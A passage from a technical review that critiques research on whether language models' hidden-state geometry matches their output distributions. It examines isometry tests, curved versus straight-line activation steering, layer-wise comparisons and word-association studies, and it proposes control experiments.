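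This safeguard makes more sense for a surface, where paths between different pairs of sites can run through different places. On a loop of weekdays, every path runs along the same curve. The paths from Monday to Thursday and from Tuesday to Friday overlap between Tuesday and Thursday, but the safeguard still allows a point on one to be compared with a point on the other. All the remaining distances are still made up of parts of the same seven steps.

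We can check this with the five answers whose step lengths disagreed completely. If we add one halfway point per pair, assume constant speed along each step and apply the exclusion rule, 75 distances remain. The extra points raise the correlation from 0.875 for the original ten distances to 0.93, although the step lengths disagree as much as before.

As Wurgaft and colleagues describe it, the rule would also remove every direct distance between answers, because any two centroids lie on the path between them. Only distances that involve an added point would remain. The age and cylinder tasks have no added points, so there would be nothing left to correlate. Their scores must therefore use the direct distances, which means they are calculated differently from the other four.

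### Why straight lines scored lower

Straight-line distance scored lower in every task, and much lower for ages, at 0.36. Wurgaft and colleagues see this as evidence that ordinary steering is wrong to assume a flat geometry. But the lower scores come from comparing straight lines in one space with curves in the other. The researchers report no comparison that uses straight lines in both.

Straight-line distance and distance along a curve can disagree even within a single space. Suppose that in both hidden space and output space, the straight-line distance between ages $\ell$ years apart is $1-e^{-\ell/1.5}$ (0.49 for one year, 0.74 for two and 0.96 for five), and the steps along the curve are all equal. The two geometries are then identical, and using the same kind of distance in both spaces gives $r=1$. But using straight-line distance in hidden space and distance along the curve in output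 space gives $r=0.36$.

The match with the reported score is a coincidence, because the 1.5 was chosen only for illustration. But the example shows that the difference between 0.36 and 0.999 could arise even if straight-line distances matched perfectly. Saturation would make straight-line output distances level off too.

The lower scores are more informative about the hidden states. They use straight-line distances between hidden states rather than sums of steps, so random hidden states would score about zero. If the outputs change by similar amounts from one answer to the next, the output distance along the curve is close to the number of steps between answers. In that case, the score of 0.89 for weekdays means that days further apart in the week generally have hidden states further apart. The relationship is weaker for letters and months, and weakest for ages. These scores support the claim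 that the hidden states reflect the order of the answers, but they provide little evidence about the outputs, because the output distances already include that order.

### Who supplies the order

Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order themselves for letters and ages. For the grid and the cylinder, they supplied the coordinates of the sites they had used to generate the prompts. The order came from the hidden states only for weekdays and months, and the researchers still chose to close the curve into a loop.

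Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, make a similar criticism of the method as a steering tool. The method needs labelled centroids, an order for them and a decision about whether the ends join, and these choices fix the general shape before fitting starts. They also doubt that a smooth curve exists in the model. Their data for each task consist of a few hundred facts, each in about 21 wordings, so the hidden states form a finite set of clusters. They claim only that a smooth curve can be a useful approximation.

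As an alternative, they trained a small encoder network on the same four arithmetic tasks. It gives each hidden state new coordinates so that the straight-line distance between two states reproduces the Hellinger distance between their outputs. Training requires a list of the possible answers, but not their order, centroids or prompt labels. The encoder can't replace the isometry test, because training makes the new distances match the output distances.

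Oozeer and colleagues steered the model with the encoder, which was given no order, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the fitted output curve. The encoder stayed closer to that curve than the spline did with weekdays and months, but it did worse with letters and ages, where the spline had received the true order. They link the worse result to the larger number of possible answers in those two tasks. Their measure may also favour the spline, since they kept the original output curve, which passes through the answers in that same order.

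On the grid, supplied coordinates can hide large differences between outputs. An ideal predictor would give each neighbour of the current site the same average probability, which is a quarter for sites away from the edge. Two adjacent sites have no neighbours in common, so their outputs don't overlap. This is because every move changes the colour of the square, as on a chessboard, so the neighbours of one site are the opposite colour to the neighbours of the other.

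| Position of two sites away from the edge | Neighbours in common | Hellinger distance between ideal outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| Diagonally adjacent | 2 of 4 | 0.707 |
| Two apart in the same row | 1 of 4 | 0.866 |

Measured by straight-line distance, the outputs of side-by-side sites are as different as possible, and those of diagonally adjacent sites are the most similar. An MDS map of these distances would separate the sites by colour instead of showing a grid. Llama is not an ideal predictor, so its distances would be less extreme, but its predictions have to resemble this pattern if it does the task well.

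Wurgaft and colleagues instead found a clean grid in the output space, because they measured distances along a surface laid out in grid coordinates. They measured the distance between two sites by mapping the straight segment between them in those coordinates onto the surface and taking the length of the resulting curve. Longer segments usually give longer curves in both hidden space and output space. The curve is not necessarily the shortest path on the surface, although the term "geodesic distance" suggests that it is.

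The hidden states still seem to reflect where the sites lie, since straight-line distances between them scored 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. The model must have worked this out from the sequence of nouns, because nothing in its training links "film" and "rain" in this way. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the hidden-state surface bulges like part of a sphere, and attribute this to the random walk visiting central sites more often than those at the edge. One could test the match between hidden states and outputs by checking whether the outputs show the same uneven spacing when no one supplies the coordinates.

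### Mountain Car

Wurgaft and colleagues also applied the test to a model that predicts images from Mountain Car, a standard control problem. A car in a valley has to drive back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb out. The model receives the current image and an action, and predicts the next image. Its encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, which serve as the hidden state.

The test used hidden states from 100 runs, averaged by the car's position, and a curve fitted through the averages. Across all 1,225 pairs of 50 positions on the curve, distances along the curve in hidden-state space had a correlation of 0.996 with distances along the matching curve in output-distribution space. The correlation fell to 0.06 when hidden-state distances were measured in straight lines instead.

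A model that predicts images has no output distribution over positions, so they had to construct one. They placed 128 points $\mu_b$ along the hidden-state curve, one for each small range of positions, and assigned probabilities to a hidden state $v$ by

$$p_b=\frac{e^{-\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert/0.5}}{\sum_{b'}e^{-\lVert v-\mu_{b'}\rVert/0.5}}.$$

The probability of a position is therefore high when the hidden state is close to that position's point. This formula does not include the model's predicted image. Both sets of distances come from the same hidden states and the same fitted curve, so their agreement is not evidence about the model's behaviour.

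The formula nearly implies a scaled isometry along the curve, so we can estimate the agreement in advance. As $v$ moves along the curve, the distribution moves with it and keeps its shape. Where the points $\mu_b$ are close together and evenly spaced, and the curve is nearly straight over a distance of about 0.5, each small step in hidden space adds about 0.71 times its length to the path in output space. The sliding bell curves of Teoh and colleagues show the same effect.

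The low score for straight lines also comes from the mixed comparison. Images of the car at opposite ends of the valley, at the left wall and near the goal, produce similar hidden states, so the curve almost meets itself. The formula gives nearby hidden states nearly the same distribution, so the constructed outputs for these two positions would also be close in a straight line. But the test used the distance along the output curve, which is large.

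Goodfire's public demonstration of Mountain Car has a related limitation. When the user moves the car along a path through hidden space, the displayed frame is a softmax-weighted blend of the 20 nearest recorded images. A blurred frame indicates that the path has moved away from recorded hidden states, but not what the model would predict there. Independent evidence would have to come from the model's own decoder, which produces the predicted images. One could decode each hidden state, find the car in the resulting image, and compare distances between the car's positions with distances between hidden states.

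### Controls that could separate order from geometry

The most direct control would be to shuffle the weekdays, fit both curves through them in the shuffled order, and compute the correlation again. After many shuffles, the score for the true order could be compared with the rest. In the toy model, the true order scored 1 and a wrong order scored 0.997, so the true order would have almost no advantage.

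An ordinary Mantel test wouldn't reveal this problem because it shuffles only one of the two finished matrices, which destroys their shared order. The control works only if both curves follow the same shuffled order.

Comparing straight-line distances between centroids in both spaces would avoid using the curves. Wurgaft and colleagues already have the centroids, and the comparison requires no order and no added points. It would be a demanding test for ages because Hellinger distance saturates, so Bhattacharyya distance might work better there. If the correlation remained high with either measure, it would be much better evidence than the 0.999 correlation along the curves.

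A researcher who wants to keep the curves could correlate only the distances between neighbouring answers. In the five-answer example, this gives −1 instead of 0.875. Weekdays have only seven such distances, but ages have 90, enough to see whether neighbouring ages that are unusually close in the hidden states are also unusually close in the outputs. Slow drifts along the sequence could still produce a correlation by chance, as in the ecological data of Guillot and Rousset, so the significance test would have to allow for them.

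Holding out answers would test whether the curves describe more than the points used to fit them. For example, one could fit both curves without age 47, then find the point on each curve closest to the omitted centroid in that space. If the geometries match, both points should lie about the same fraction of the way from 46 to 48. For a completely confident model, the output for 47 would be equally far from every point on the output curve, so the test would show that the output space has no position for 47 between 46 and 48, even though the along-curve score would still be close to 1.

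In a further analysis, Wurgaft and colleagues looked at structure that comes from differences in the model's confidence rather than from the order of the answers. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model in the same family, about intervals of up to 20 days, and grouped the hidden states at layer 70 by both day and interval length. The groups formed a series of loops, stacked into a curved cylinder. Longer intervals made the model less certain of the day, so position along the cylinder seems to reflect the spread of the output distribution. They show this in a plot and don't report a correlation between hidden-state distances and output distances, but the same data would allow a test in which the order of the days doesn't predict all the distances.

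They acknowledge choosing simple cases, with well-defined concepts and wordings written to isolate those concepts. The possible outputs are also the concept's own values, such as day names or ages, so its geometry appears directly in their probabilities. They note that fitting the curves relied on knowing how the answers relate to one another, and that a method without this knowledge would apply far more widely. They leave open whether the outputs reveal a geometry comparable to that of the hidden states for refusals, flattery or persuasion, where no single next token expresses the concept.

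## Does the match hold at other layers and for other behaviour?

Wurgaft and colleagues ran their isometry test at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks whose answers have an obvious order or layout. Other researchers have since compared hidden states with behaviour at every layer, using ordinary text and thousands of nouns. They found a match, but a much looser one. For next-token predictions it appears mainly in the last third of the layers, while for word associations it is usually strongest much earlier.

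### From layer to layer

Haim and McNamee compared hidden-state distances with output divergences at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used two sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, one with 15 tokens per passage and the other with 500 to 600, so each Spearman correlation covers 499,500 pairs. Each point is a single passage's hidden state rather than a centroid, and the passages have no natural order that could produce a correlation by itself.

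| Token | Distance between hidden states | Correlation with outputs, first two thirds of layers | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final full stop | Angular or Euclidean | Positive, rising slowly | Positive, highest |
| Fourth from the end | Angular | About zero | Positive |
| Fourth from the end | Euclidean | Negative or about zero | Rising from negative towards zero |
| Fourth from the end, words shuffled | Angular | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |

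In the months task, the boundary between the two phases is the layer where shifts at the last token start to affect the answer more than shifts at the word for the interval. The boundary is at about the same depth for questions about weekdays and clock times.

In the early layers, the hidden state at a token mostly describes that token and the text before it. For example, "a" and "the" start as different vectors although similar words can follow both, so the distance between their early hidden states poorly predicts the distance between their outputs. Later layers turn this description into a prediction of the next token. The shuffled passages suggest that the match also depends on a coherent context.

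Direction matters more than length partly because these models rescale their hidden states, but even without rescaling, differences in length can make the distance between states a poor measure of how much their outputs differ. In the toy model, the states $(1,0)$ and $(4,0)$ are 3 apart and both favour spring, with a symmetrised KL divergence of 1.43. The states for spring and summer are only 1.41 apart, but their divergence is 3.05. The angles within the pairs, 0 and 90 degrees, rank them in the same order as the divergences.

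In the months task, Haim and McNamee also changed the direction and length of the last token's hidden state separately. First, they gave it the average direction for another month and kept its length. In the last third of the layers, this moved the model's preference towards the other month. Changing only the length, to match the other month's average, had almost no effect at any layer.

The result for length is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change can be no larger than the difference between the two months' average lengths. In the toy model, where all four hidden states have length 1, there would be no change. The experiment also always acts on the same final word, "is". This setup resembles the full-stop case, where Euclidean distance also matched the outputs, so the experiment does not test the case where the two distances disagree.

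The pattern across layers may depend on model size. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* tests whether the distances in a layer lie more along the directions that the unembedding vectors use than along random sets of directions of the same size. They did, by 9 to 24 standard deviations at the best layer, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. Models whose hidden states have at least 2,048 entries kept this alignment in their late layers during training. Models with at most 1,024 entries gradually lost it there even while their predictions kept improving, so better prediction doesn't require late-layer distances to line up with the output directions.

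### One word in two sentences

A study of ambiguous words seems at first to contradict the finding that angular distance matches outputs best in late layers. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) put the same word, such as "bank" or "mouse", in two different sentences and followed its two hidden states through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a next-token distribution at every layer by applying the unembedding vectors to that layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's.

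In Qwen, the median cosine distance between the two states rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. The other two models showed a similar but smaller rise and fall. The KL divergence, however, kept growing, and in GPT-2 Small it averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late layers. Replacing one late hidden state with the other still made about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens match those of the other sentence. Scott and colleagues conclude that cosine distance in late layers understates how well a model separates the meanings.

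This is compatible with what Haim and McNamee found, because Scott and colleagues compare average distances across layers, while a correlation compares pairs within one layer. Raising $k$ from 2 to 10 in the toy model increases the KL divergence between neighbouring seasons from 1.5 to 10 without changing any angle, but opposite seasons are still further apart than neighbouring ones in both spaces. Predictions that grow sharper with depth could have the same effect in a real model.

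Some of Scott and colleagues' sentences also don't serve their purpose, because the words that clarify a word's meaning come after it. These models process text from left to right, so in "The bank of the river was muddy" the hidden state at "bank" cannot reflect "river". The difference between the two states must come from the words before "bank", which may give little information about its meaning.

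### Word associations

Schiekiera and colleagues ran their two word-association tasks on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 frequent English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

In the forced-choice task, each prompt gives the model a cue noun and 16 other nouns, and the model picks the two most closely related to the cue. For "dog", it might pick "cat" and "leash". After 313 trials, every other noun in the vocabulary has appeared with the cue exactly once. In the free-association task, the prompt contains only the cue, and the model produces five associated words. Schiekiera and colleagues ran this task 126 times per cue, with random sampling.

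Each cue gets a row of counts, with one entry for every possible response. Schiekiera and colleagues gave more weight to responses that were unusually common for a given cue, then measured the similarity of two cues as the cosine between their weighted rows. "Dog" and "wolf" are similar by this measure if they lead to the same responses, even if the model never picks one as a response to the other.

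They computed the hidden-state similarities from the cue's own hidden state in four settings. Three were fixed prompts: the instructions for each task and the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" The fourth was an average over 50 web sentences containing the noun. Before computing cosines, they subtracted the average vector of all the nouns, which removes the kind of shared component that distorts angles.

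| Compared with a model's hidden-state similarities | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

These figures average over all models, layers and settings. The two tasks give such different results largely because most pairs of nouns share no responses in free association. A model produced about 22 different words per cue, out of many thousands, so the similarity between two unrelated cues is usually zero. In forced choice, a model picked about 610 of the 4,999 other nouns for each cue. Even two unrelated cues would share about 74 choices by chance, so their similarity can still distinguish distant pairs from very distant ones.

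The forced-choice correlation peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the network in the three fixed prompts, but at about 72 per cent for the average over sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the word's meaning by mixing senses and topics. The next token may also contribute. In the fixed prompts, a question mark, a full stop or a line break always follows the cue, so a late hidden state that mainly serves to predict that token need not differ much between "dog" and "wolf". In natural sentences, the next word varies with the noun, so the states could stay distinct into later layers.

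Haim and McNamee compare a hidden state with the prediction made at the same position, whereas Schiekiera and colleagues compare the cue's hidden state with choices the model makes later in the text. The early peak therefore doesn't conflict with the late match for next-token outputs.

Most of the information in a model's choices about its hidden states is common to all eight models. To measure the rest, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on 80 per cent of the nouns and predicted hidden-state similarities among the remaining 20 per cent. FastText, BERT and the other seven models together explained 56.9 per cent of the variation on average. Adding the model's own behaviour raised this to 58.7 per cent, with almost all of the gain coming from forced choice. The gain was much larger in a few cases, reaching 15.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B with hidden states averaged over sentences.

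Forced choices differ between models. A classifier given a noun's similarities to 1,000 other nouns correctly identified which of the eight models had made the choices in 99.96 per cent of cases. Its accuracy was 58.7 per cent with free association, against 12.5 per cent by chance. But models could differ in how they answer, for example in how strongly they prefer words near the start of a list, without any matching difference in their hidden states.

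This weakens the case for using behaviour to infer the geometry inside a closed model. If the closed model resembles these eight, averaging the hidden-state similarities of open models would give a better estimate than asking the closed model 313 questions about every noun.

### Structure that a model fails to use

A model can learn relations between nouns in training, but Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied arrangements that a model can learn only from its prompt. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' grid task, they assigned unrelated words to positions on a grid and showed the model a random walk through it. The grids had 16 or 25 words. They also arranged 16 or 25 words in a line and showed the model pairs of neighbouring words. They tested OLMo 2 13B and the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3.

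They averaged each word's hidden states over a window of 50 tokens and correlated the straight-line distances between these averages with the number of steps between the words on the grid. They also computed the share of the total squared distance that lies between neighbours,

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. On a four-by-four grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours, so a random arrangement gives an $E$ of about 0.2. Hidden states laid out exactly like the grid would give 0.0375. As the walks grew longer, the hidden states generally came to resemble the grid by both measures.

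Lepori and colleagues then varied where the walk appeared. In one condition, it was part of the model's own response, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. The models reliably named a permitted neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second. Yet the hidden states during the walk resembled the grid about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better when the models struggled. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 words did not help.

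In a second experiment, the walk was followed by a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk gives 33 per cent. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so learning the rule was not their main difficulty.

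Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because they are detectable but don't affect the response. The small transformers of Shai and colleagues also stored information that was not reflected in their next-token outputs, but that information was useful for later tokens. In Lepori and colleagues' work, the later task needs the grid, and the model still fails to use it.

The failure depends on position, since hidden states for the same words resembled the grid less closely in the examples of the rule than during the walk. The grid structure was therefore already weaker where the model had to use it. An isometry test on hidden states and outputs from the same late position could still find a match, because both might lack the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues took both from the token at the end of the walk, where the model can use the grid immediately. Their high score for the grid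 does not imply that the same geometry would guide a later answer.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given explicit coordinates. Lepori and colleagues could not inspect these models' hidden states, so the failures could mean either that the hidden states did not encode the grid or that the models could not use it. Newer models may do better.

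### What differs between the tests

| Study | One point represents | Distance between hidden states | Output or behaviour | Where the match is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | All prompts with one answer | Along a fitted curve or surface | Probabilities of the answers, with the rest pooled | Tested only at layer 28 of 32 |
| Haim and McNamee | One token in one passage | Angular and Euclidean | Next-token distribution | Last third of the layers |
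| Schiekiera and colleagues | One noun | Cosine | Words chosen or produced | About 30% of depth, or 72% for averages |
| Scott and colleagues | One word in one sentence | Cosine | Next-token distribution estimated at each layer | No correlation between distances |
| Lepori and colleagues | One word within a 50-token window | Euclidean | Accuracy | No comparison with output distances |

These differences make the scores hard to compare. The correlations of up to 0.999 in Llama 3.1 8B come from distances along curves that share an order, while the 0.43 for forced choice comes from nouns that have no inherent order. The 0.43 is arguably better evidence of a match, because random hidden states would give a correlation of about zero in that test.

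Averaging can raise or lower a score. A centroid of seven weekday prompts cancels much of the variation unrelated to the answer, so single hidden states would probably give a weaker match. But averaging over 50 unrelated sentences lowered the forced-choice correlation to 0.35, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the fixed prompts. The choice of outcomes also matters, since only the weekday task pools all non-answer words.

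Wurgaft and colleagues' 49 weekday prompts would be enough to separate some of these effects. One could start with Euclidean distances between centroids at layer 28, then change one condition at a time: single states instead of centroids, angles instead of distances, the full vocabulary instead of only the answers, and finally another layer instead of layer 28.

The comparisons in the table do not cover refusal or other abstract behaviours, distributions over whole answers, or hidden states in models with more than 32 billion parameters. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) studies behaviour in a broader sense by comparing hidden states where a behaviour is present with ones where it is absent. The two groups occupy distinct low-dimensional regions. This separation could help detect the behaviour, but it does not show whether hidden states that are further apart also lead to more different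 outputs.

For refusal, the result would depend heavily on what counts as the output. Suppose a model refuses two requests, one about weapons and one about stolen passwords, each with probability 0.99. If the only outcomes are refusing and complying, the output distance is zero however far apart the hidden states are. Using the full text of the answers would preserve the difference, but the Hellinger distance would saturate, as it does with repeated sampling. An overlap of 0.9 at each of 100 independent tokens would give a total overlap of about 0.00003, or a Bhattacharyya distance of 10.5.

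## Does a high correlation show that the geometry causes the output?

A high correlation between two sets of distances does not show that one causes the other. Steering experiments provide better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they show that the hidden states at layer 28 affect the answer and suggest that later layers use many of the directions in which those states vary most. They don't yet show that distances or curvature matter, because similar steering results could occur in a model whose hidden states are all equally far apart.

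### Two causal questions

The hidden state affects the output, since the model computes the output from it. Replacing the hidden state at a particular layer and token with one from another prompt can show whether the rest of the model uses it.

Whether the distances matter is harder to test, partly because each distance is between hidden states from two different runs. While the model answers a question about Monday, it has no hidden state for Thursday, so it can't compute the distance between them. A claim that distances cause the output therefore has to be about how later layers respond when one state changes. If that claim is true, a longer step along the curve of hidden states should move the output proportionally further, because later layers respond to the directions of that step.

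A curved path and a straight path between the same two hidden states may produce different outputs along the way.

### Three structures with the same correlation

In the original toy model, later layers read the geometry, because the softmax turns each position on the circle into probabilities.

The answer could also affect the hidden state and the output separately. Suppose the toy model computes the season at an earlier token and writes the circle into the last token's hidden state, but a later layer overwrites it with a fresh copy from the earlier token. The hidden states before the overwriting would match the outputs perfectly, but changing them would have no effect on the outputs. This is more plausible in early layers, since Haim and McNamee found that changes at the last token mattered mainly in the final third of the network.

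Finally, later layers might use only a small part of the geometry, as in the four-season model with the inert copy. If the copy is five times the size of the circle, spring becomes $(1,0,5,0)$ and autumn $(-1,0,-5,0)$. Neighbouring seasons are then 7.2 apart and opposite seasons 10.2, so $r$ is still 1. The copy accounts for 96 per cent of every squared distance, but moving it doesn't change any probability.

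| Structure | Correlation $r$ | Spring prompt with autumn's whole hidden state | Spring prompt with only autumn's large copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers read the circle | 1 | Autumn | No copy to move |
| The answer shapes both separately | 1 | Spring | No copy to move |
| A large unread copy dominates the distances | 1 | Autumn | Spring |

Replacing the whole hidden state can therefore show that the answer shapes the hidden-state geometry and the output separately. But this test can't detect whether the geometry comes from a copy of the answer that the model doesn't use, because the replacement changes that copy along with the entries that do affect the output.

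### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama between pairs of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, along two paths connecting their hidden-state centroids. One path followed the fitted curve through the answers in between, and the other was a straight line. They placed 50 points on each path, inserted each point at the last token of 16 prompts, and recorded the outputs.

Along the curve, the probability moved from each answer to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any of the answers.

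To measure how natural the outputs were, they summed, over the 50 points, the Bhattacharyya distance from each output to the nearest point on the fitted output curve.

| Task | Curved steering | Straight steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight steering strayed 2.6 to 3 times as far from the output curve in every task. For weekdays, both paths stayed fairly close to the curve, with average distances per point of about 0.019 for straight steering and 0.007 for the other path. Wurgaft and colleagues report $p<0.001$ for each comparison, but the 42 weekday paths share only seven centroids, so they are not independent observations.

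The experiment shows that later layers use the hidden state at layer 28, because neither path would have changed the answer if those layers overwrote it. But most of the distance between hidden states could still come from a copy that later layers don't use. In the toy model with the large copy, curved steering would produce exactly the same outputs as in the original, because it moves the small circle and the copy together.

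Curved steering can also do better than straight-line steering when there is no geometry to follow. Suppose each season has its own entry, so spring's hidden state is $(1,0,0,0)$, summer's is $(0,1,0,0)$ and so on, with $k=10$. All four hidden states are equally far apart, and so are all four outputs. Halfway along the straight line from spring to autumn, the output is split almost evenly between those two seasons. If we form the output curve by joining the four outputs in calendar order with great-circle arcs, this halfway output is 0.34 from the nearest point on the curve. If we steer through summer instead, the output stays within 0.003 of the curve.

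The researcher draws the hidden-state curve and the output curve through the answers in the same order. If each hidden-state centroid produces its own answer's output, a path along the hidden-state curve meets the output curve at every answer, wherever the centroids lie. A straight path skips the answers in between, so it scores worse.

In the original toy model, a path of straight pieces works better than a curved one. If we move in a straight line from spring to summer and then in another from summer to autumn, the outputs follow the great-circle arcs exactly. They stray by up to 0.007 if we move around the circle, and by up to 0.097 if we move in a direct line from spring to autumn. A path of straight pieces through the centroids would be a useful control for Llama. If it did as well as the fitted curve, the order of the answers would explain the result without the curvature between them.

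Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced different parts of the hidden state in the two methods. Curved steering replaced only the 64 principal components, while straight steering replaced the whole vector with a mixture of two averages. Keeping part of the original state preserves information specific to the prompt, which may make the output more natural. It may also weaken the steering, and the score doesn't distinguish a natural transition from a weak one. An intervention that did nothing would score well because every output would stay close to natural.

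They also steered on the five-by-five grid of nouns. Following the fitted surface moved the predicted position along either axis while leaving its position on the other nearly unchanged. Steering in a straight line again made the probability jump. They argue that the hidden geometry must constrain the output, because the arrangement of the nouns is new to the model and so training statistics can't explain the match. But every prompt contains the random walk, which could shape the distances in both spaces.

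### Searching from the outputs back to the hidden states

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points on the output curve between two answers and searched for a path of hidden states that would produce those outputs. They started with a straight line and adjusted it to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the actual and chosen outputs, averaged over 16 prompts.

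They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the fitted curve of hidden states. To compute their $R^2$, they divided the sum of squared distances from the path's points to the curve by the sum of squared distances from those points to their average, then subtracted the result from 1. $R^2$ is 1 if every point lies on the curve.

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
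| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Unlike curved steering, this test can detect a copy that doesn't affect the output. On the path from spring to autumn through summer in the toy model with the large copy, the search would bend the first two entries, because they affect the output, but the copy would stay on a straight line. The path's $R^2$ would be about 0.01. Without the copy, $R^2$ would be about 0.90, because the search would find two straight pieces that stay near the circle.

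The weekday score of 0.77 is therefore evidence that later layers use many of the directions in which the hidden states vary most. An unread copy as dominant as the one in the toy model would have produced a much lower score. But three features of the experimental design could have raised the scores.

First, the search could change only the first 32 principal components. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that this gave it less freedom than the curve and the straight line, which use all 64. But the restriction also kept the search to the directions in which natural hidden states vary most. If it could have changed all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, it might have found quite different paths with the same outputs.

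The scoring also ignores some departures from the curve. It projects both paths onto the directions that contain 99 per cent of the fitted path's variation before computing $R^2$, so the score would not fall if the search strayed in other directions. The straight line benefits very little from this, because it joins two points on the curve and hardly leaves those directions.

For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on hidden states whose length departed from a steady progression between the lengths at the two ends. This was meant to prevent shortcuts through unusually long hidden states. Such shortcuts would mean that more than one path can produce the chosen outputs.

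The penalty could also bend a path towards the curve regardless of the output. In the original toy model, every point on the circle has length 1, but the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring seasons has length 0.71, so the penalty would push it outwards, towards the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues did not use the penalty for weekdays, so it can't explain the 0.77 there. This makes weekdays the most convincing of the four results.

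The search also closely recovered the curve in Mountain Car, but it was nearly certain to do so because the researchers constructed the output from the hidden state's position relative to that curve.

### Steering with the same components

Oozeer and colleagues compared straight and curved steering more evenly, replacing the same 64 components for both paths in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also steered with their learned metric, the encoder trained to reproduce distances between outputs, but in that case they replaced the whole vector. The table gives each method's distance from the fitted output curve. These distances seem to be on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so they are comparable only with one another.

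| Task | Straight line, 64 components | Curve, 64 components | Learned metric, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

When both paths use the same components, the curve's advantage over the straight line almost disappears. Neither path steered the model well for weekdays, which may explain this result and makes the outputs weak evidence about curvature. The target day was the most likely token at the end of the path for only 29 per cent of pairs, and at more than 95 per cent of the points along the way, the most likely token was not a day.

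The comparison is more informative for months and ages, where the target was always the most likely token at the end. The curve also passed through 82 per cent of the intermediate months and 95 per cent of the intermediate ages, but its outputs were slightly further from the output curve than the straight line's outputs.

The learned metric gave the target more probability than the other two methods did in every task, even for letters and ages, where its outputs were furthest from the output curve. For ages, the target's final probability was 0.785 with the learned metric and 0.138 with the other two methods.

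Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only the learned metric replaces the whole vector. They also trained 15 weekday encoders that used just the 64 components, and all gave almost the same results as straight steering. Much of the learned metric's advantage may therefore come from replacing the whole vector. But in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, the method that replaced the whole vector did worse. The effect may depend on the prompts, the version of the model or the path.

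For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the pullback metric directly by differentiating through the last few layers. Its paths differed from those of the learned metric by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. They conclude that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric.

But both searches began with a straight line, so they would also agree if neither had moved far from it. Oozeer and colleagues suggest comparing straight and curved steering with the whole vector as a control for future work. If a straight line did as well as the learned metric in that comparison, learning a curved geometry would have added nothing.

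### Changing a mean without changing the spread

A different test uses numbers drawn from a normal distribution to check whether steering the mean also changes the spread. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number roughly matched that distribution. For means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the hidden states lay along a curve.

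They then steered last-layer hidden states from lists with a mean of 300 towards those from lists with a mean of 700. In their plots, when steering in a straight line had brought the mean to 500, the output was far more spread out than it should have been. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

This is a clear example of an unwanted side effect, but the curve again has a built-in advantage because it passes through the average hidden state for lists with a mean of 500, which produces roughly the right output.

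Curvature alone doesn't explain the extra spread either. At the last layer, the state halfway between two others gives the geometric mean of their outputs, apart from the model's final rescaling. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, this is

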